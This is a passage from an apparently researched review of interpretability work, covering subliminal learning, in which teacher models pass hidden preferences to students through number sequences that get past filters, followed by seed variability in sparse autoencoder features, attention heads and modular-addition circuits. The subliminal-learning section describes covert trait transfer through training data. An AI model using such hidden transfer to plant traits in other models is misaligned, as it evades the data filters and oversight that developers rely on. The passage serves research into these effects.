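One explanation is that the signal lies in how often the teacher writes each number. To test this, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. They then replaced every number in the untuned model's replies with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. The new sequences had the teacher's frequencies but no meaningful order and no connection to the prompt.

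In Pythia-160M, these sequences kept 40 to 92% of the transfer within the same model, across four animals and three versions of the model. In OLMo-1B they kept only 5 to 36%. Transfer depended on which numbers were frequent. When the researchers kept the shape of the distribution but assigned the frequencies to different numbers, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six tests.

The Pythia result is less striking than it looks because the teachers' replies averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers, so there was almost no order to lose. The artificial sequences had about ten numbers each, so they also gave students many more draws from the distribution. For one model and animal, cutting these sequences to one number each reduced the share of transfer kept from 62% to 29%. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling numbers between replies removed most of the effect.

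Number frequencies can explain how a preference gets past a filter, but not why training a model on data in which certain numbers appear more often makes it prefer dogs. Zur and colleagues proposed that some number tokens and animal names are entangled in the output layer, so that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which transfer persisted without the entangled tokens.

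### A single steering direction

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns one direction in its internal activity. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour. They calculated one for the teacher:

v = average activity with the instruction − average activity with a neutral instruction

As the student trained on numbers, its activity shifted in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they added v to a model with no instruction, the numbers it produced did pass on the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed over half of the acquired behaviour.

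This account covers the case that the theorem leaves out, where the teacher is given an instruction and its weights are unchanged. It also helps explain why some preferences pass more easily than others. Across 16 animals, the effect of adding the vector directly correlated at 0.75 with how well students acquired the preference. For four animals, the vector had no effect and students did not acquire the preference.

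It could also explain why transfer between models is weak. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, so a direction that helps one model predict its own numbers should not help another much. In a test with Qwen and OLMo models, adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written.

Results from Tang and colleagues limit this account. They compared 102 teachers that all preferred dogs and found that, after controlling for the strength of each teacher's preference, the effect of the teacher's steering vector no longer helped predict transfer. However, their comparison covered only one animal, while Blank and colleagues compared different animals.

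Blank and colleagues also reported that training needs an optimiser such as Adam, because a few very large gradients drown out the signal in plain gradient descent. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found transfer without Adam or LoRA. Tang and colleagues did too, using a learning rate several hundred times higher than the one used with Adam in the LoRA runs.

### Shared random structure

On a third account, the link between animals and numbers is an accident of the model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, contrast this with a meaningful link, such as a preference for cats leading to more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Random changes to the weights should weaken the link if it is meaningful, but create more such links if it is accidental.

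Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise's standard deviation was 10% of the original weights' standard deviation in Gemma and 15% in Llama. Averaged over ten seeds, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama.

This supports the idea of accidental links, but noise could also strengthen transfer by making the models easier to change. Giving the teacher and student different noise would help to separate the two explanations, because the extra transfer should disappear if it depends on accidental links that the two models share.

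Hadley and Gultepe also found evidence against a single steering direction. When they gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector, the student learned a similar vector. When they used an instruction instead, the student acquired the preference at least as well but did not learn a similar vector. They built their vector from questions about animals, while Blank and colleagues built theirs from the instruction itself, so the student may have learned a direction that the comparison missed. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on numbers from a teacher with an instruction, which is harder to reconcile with the single-direction account.

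Shared accidents would explain why transfer is strongest within one model and why a common random start can help, but not why traits pass between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures and share no random weights. That weaker effect may come from associations that both models learned from human text. Feng and colleagues describe a related case in which the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers. Preferences then pass between model families, and people and other models can often find subtle traces of them in the text. If shared accidents and learned associations both carry traits, taking training data from an unrelated model would remove most of the hidden transfer, but not all.

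## Features and attention heads that differ between runs

A steering vector from one model may not work in another. Other findings in interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, may also fail to transfer. Researchers usually examine one model, find a feature or attention head that seems to do a particular job, and hope the finding holds for other models.

Chance can affect a finding about a model's features or attention heads in two ways. Many analysis tools have random starting weights of their own, so rerunning a tool on the same model may give a different answer. A second model trained from another seed may also lack the structure the tool found in the first.

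Differences between repeated searches of one model are easy to confuse with differences between training runs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search of already trained models, such as GPT-2, for the circuit (the set of connections that carries out one task) behind the concept of animacy. Under the heading "Comparison with random initializations", it reports that three seeds gave nearly the same circuit, with a mean overlap of 0.86 to 1. The seeds affected only the search, so this shows that the search is repeatable, but a retrained GPT-2 might still have a different circuit.

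### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model's activity at one position in a text is a list of numbers, h. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few features, chosen from a much longer list:

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)  and  ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here z holds one number per feature, which is zero if the feature is inactive. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The common TopK version keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the sum. Training adjusts the weights to make ĥ close to h. Researchers or another language model then read the texts that activate a feature and write a short explanation of it.

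Some researchers hope that SAEs will list all of a model's features, which might let them check that a model never lies. For that to work, the list must not depend on the SAE's own seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both SAEs and varied only the initial weights.

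The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired features from different runs one to one by similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. The share was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights.

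Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. Failing to find a feature with one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

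### Why the reported overlap ranges from 30% to 75%

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar one. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

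| Source | Activity analysed | Features per SAE | What had to match | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder direction | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | encoder and decoder directions | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder directions | 30% |

The number of features probably explains much of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they made the SAEs larger. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the same trend for its Gemini SAEs, where the share of features that matched across seeds fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest SAE also kept 64 active features instead of 32, which by itself tends to reduce overlap. But the number of matching features rose from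 470 to 17,856, even as the number that depended on the seed also increased.

The difference in matching rules also matters, since Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder weights to agree. Pairing features one to one, rather than letting several share a partner, made almost no difference in either study. The two studies also used different models, and no experiment separates the effects of all these factors.

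Some instability comes from the type of SAE. An older design, which penalises total feature activity instead of keeping only the k largest values, had only 0.3% unstable features on GPT-2. However, it reconstructed less of the variation in the model's activity, 83% compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active features. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

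The stable features carried most of the useful information. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. These effects are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that rarely matters there could still be important in an unusual situation. Explanations of unstable features often mentioned word fragments (39%, against 11% for stable features), while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases.

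Training several SAEs can also produce a better one. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often across many SAEs, then trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activity almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

### Different features in the same plane

An unstable feature may be one of many equally good ways to describe the same activity. Suppose that part of a model's activity lies in a plane. One SAE learns three features that point at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Feature activity cannot be negative, but three directions spaced like this can still reach every point in the plane. The point (1.5, 0.87), for example, is

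2 × (the 0° feature) + 1 × (the 120° feature)

in the first SAE, and

2 × (the 60° feature) + 1 × (the 300° feature)

in the second. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. Yet the nearest directions in the two SAEs are 60° apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features would count as a match. If the activity clustered around 0°, 120° and 240°, the first SAE would usually need fewer features, and training for sparsity would favour it. If the activity were spread evenly around the plane, the seed would decide.

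Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, which is how often a single random direction in a plane would pass the 0.7 test.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also fitted the unstable features of other SAEs well. But by one measure, the unstable features occupied 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, which is far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The stable features occupied about 80%. A shared region that large leaves much undetermined. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may also make features unstable.

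### Plausible explanations of an untrained model

A feature can have a convincing explanation even if the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic tests still gave high scores to many explanations of the features. Heap and colleagues had reported the same problem in 2025. A likely reason is that even an untrained transformer passes information about each token along its residual stream, so a feature can respond reliably to one word.

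The features' stability did distinguish the two models. Many features reappeared across SAEs of the trained GPT-2, but few did for the untrained one. Rerunning an SAE with new seeds can therefore reveal a problem even when the features have good explanations. It cannot show whether another trained model would have the same features, because all the SAEs are trained on the same model.

### Attention heads in retrained models

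Finding out what a second model contains requires training it. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They used 50 seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and five seeds for each with 12 layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own pattern of how much each token attends to earlier tokens.

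For one head in one model, the stability score works as follows:

1. Record the head's attention pattern on each of 100 prompts.
2. Calculate its cosine similarity with the pattern of every head in the same layer of a second model, and average over the prompts.
3. Keep the similarity of the best match.
4. Repeat this for all the other models and average the results.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, the least stable layer was generally near the middle. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

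A score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur. Attention is never negative, so even heads that do different jobs have a positive similarity. Compare a head that attends equally to every token so far with one that attends only to the previous token. On a prompt of T tokens, their similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) / T)

which is 0.68 for five tokens, 0.54 for ten and 0.30 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, and part of that fall may come from the measure itself. They also found that heads within the first and last layers resembled one another more, which makes a good match easier to find there. The relative dip in the middle layers is therefore clearer evidence than any single score.

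Replacing Adam with AdamW, which adds weight decay, made the heads of deeper models considerably more stable and left perplexity almost unchanged.

Two of the paper's other conclusions are less certain. The residual stream seemed more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues compared it across runs using a measure that ignores rotations, so its scores and the heads' scores are not on the same scale. They also conclude that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers, but this rests on correlations that they describe as small and somewhat noisy.

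### The same ability in different layers

Attention heads that do the same thing can appear at the same time in different training runs but in different places in the model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. In every run, such heads emerged around step 1,000, though larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Their position varied more than their timing. In the 14-million-weight model, which has six layers, the strongest head was in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

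The agreement in timing is real but less precise than it looks, because Pythia's checkpoints at this stage are too far apart to show differences of a few hundred steps. The end of the warm-up may again explain part of the pattern.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split between layers for a more complex ability, telling apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" but an animal in "friendly lamb". This ability improved sharply at similar training steps in all nine runs of the smallest Pythia model, each with a different seed. The head that attended most to the word that clarified the meaning, such as "marinated", was in layer 3 in about half the runs and layer 4 in the rest.

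The two studies may describe some of the same heads. In the test sentences, the helpful word always comes just before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous token would attend to the helpful word. When Rivière and Trott inserted words between them, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the original 14-million-weight model attended to "of" instead, while the other still attended to "friendly".

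Switching off these two heads impaired the model's ability to separate meanings more than switching off other heads in the same layer did. But Rivière and Trott ran this causal test only on the original run at each of two model sizes. For the other seeds, they measured where heads attended but did not switch them off.

They attribute the split to different initial weights and say the runs trained on the same text in the same order. In PolyPythias, however, each seed also changes the data order, so either factor could have determined the layer.

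### Two algorithms for adding on a clock

Different networks may also solve the same problem by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which works like addition on a clock face with 59 hours. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found networks that place each number on a circle and add the angles. Zhong and colleagues called this the Clock algorithm and found a second one, which they called Pizza. Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the disc it lies in.

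For inputs a and b, the two algorithms score each possible answer c as

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, w is 30°. The extra factor in Pizza is 0.97 for 3 and 4, but zero for 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the answers differ (8 and 10). The networks get around this by using several circles with different angles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three it was 91.4%.

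"The Clock and the Pizza" states in its abstract that small changes to a network's settings or initialisation can change which algorithm it learns. The evidence is much stronger for settings, because the main experiments did not hold them fixed and vary only the seed. In those experiments, the Clock algorithm dominated when attention was strong and the Pizza algorithm dominated when it was weak, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock.

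*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) later re-examined how different the two algorithms are, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

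The circles can narrow down an answer in a similar way. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, consecutive numbers were 17/59 of a turn apart on one circle and 3/59 apart on another. If we leave out the extra factor, which is the same for every c, the correct answer scores 1 on both circles. An answer that is wrong by 7 scores 0.994 on the first circle but −0.62 on the second, which rules it out. Two networks can therefore use the same general method but differ in their circles and in how they combine the inputs.

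### The case for universality

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. They suggested that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, but would have to concentrate on a few important models if it were mostly false.

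The evidence supports the weaker claim that models share functions but not the parts that carry them out. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained a tiny two-layer transformer four times, with different random seeds. They measured how changes to each head's weights affected predictions for different kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and repeated phrases, and mapped the results. The four models used different heads to continue repeated phrases, but their maps looked very similar. Visual resemblance is a loose standard, but we would not expect it if the models were organised in completely different ways.

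Larger models give similar results. Tigges and colleagues, cited in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), found that the general mechanisms stayed consistent across model sizes and training checkpoints while the components involved changed. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two code models had circuits for the same concepts, but in different layers. It acknowledges that comparing two models cannot show whether initialisation, data or architecture caused the difference.

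*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a more precise version of the hypothesis. In its experiments with a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M, features from models trained with different seeds pointed in different directions but matched after a rotation. If this holds widely, a probe or steering vector from one model could work in another once researchers have found the rotation. But a rotation of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions has about 131,000 adjustable angles, so a match is convincing only on data not used to fit the rotation.

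Differences that remain after such an alignment may still matter. The 278 small transformers had similar losses, but differences in their internal activity strongly affected how well they fine-tuned. Two models that share mechanisms for common tasks may still behave differently on unusual ones.

### What one run can support

A single training run is enough to support a claim about one model. Researchers can switch off an attention head and measure the effect, or check that a feature reappears when they retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same model. A company that wants to know why its current model gave a particular answer does not need to know whether a retrained version would work the same way.

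A claim about a training recipe covers every model that the recipe might produce, so it needs several runs. If all n independent runs contain a structure, then with 95% confidence the share of all possible runs that contain it is at least

0.05^(1/n)

If a circuit appears in every training run examined, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of runs that contain it is 5% for one run, 72% for nine and 94% for fifty. A circuit found in a single GPT-2 could therefore be rare among retrained versions, although other evidence may make that unlikely.

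The claim also has to describe something that can recur across runs. Biderman and colleagues argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description, because the neurons involved are not stable. A tool that monitors a fixed attention head has the same weakness. If the smallest Pythia model were retrained with a new seed, a tool built to monitor its word-meaning head would be checking the wrong layer about half the time.

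Testing more seeds of the same model does little to support claims about language models in general. The Pythia runs share a training corpus, and their architectures differ mainly in size. Trott points out that public models are not a representative sample, since developers release them for their own research or commercial reasons. Biderman and colleagues add that most research uses models trained mainly on English but presents its conclusions as facts about language models in general.

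Trott suggests looking first for mechanisms closely tied to predicting the next token. Induction heads are a good candidate, because almost any large collection of text contains repeated phrases, and researchers have found these heads in models of many sizes.
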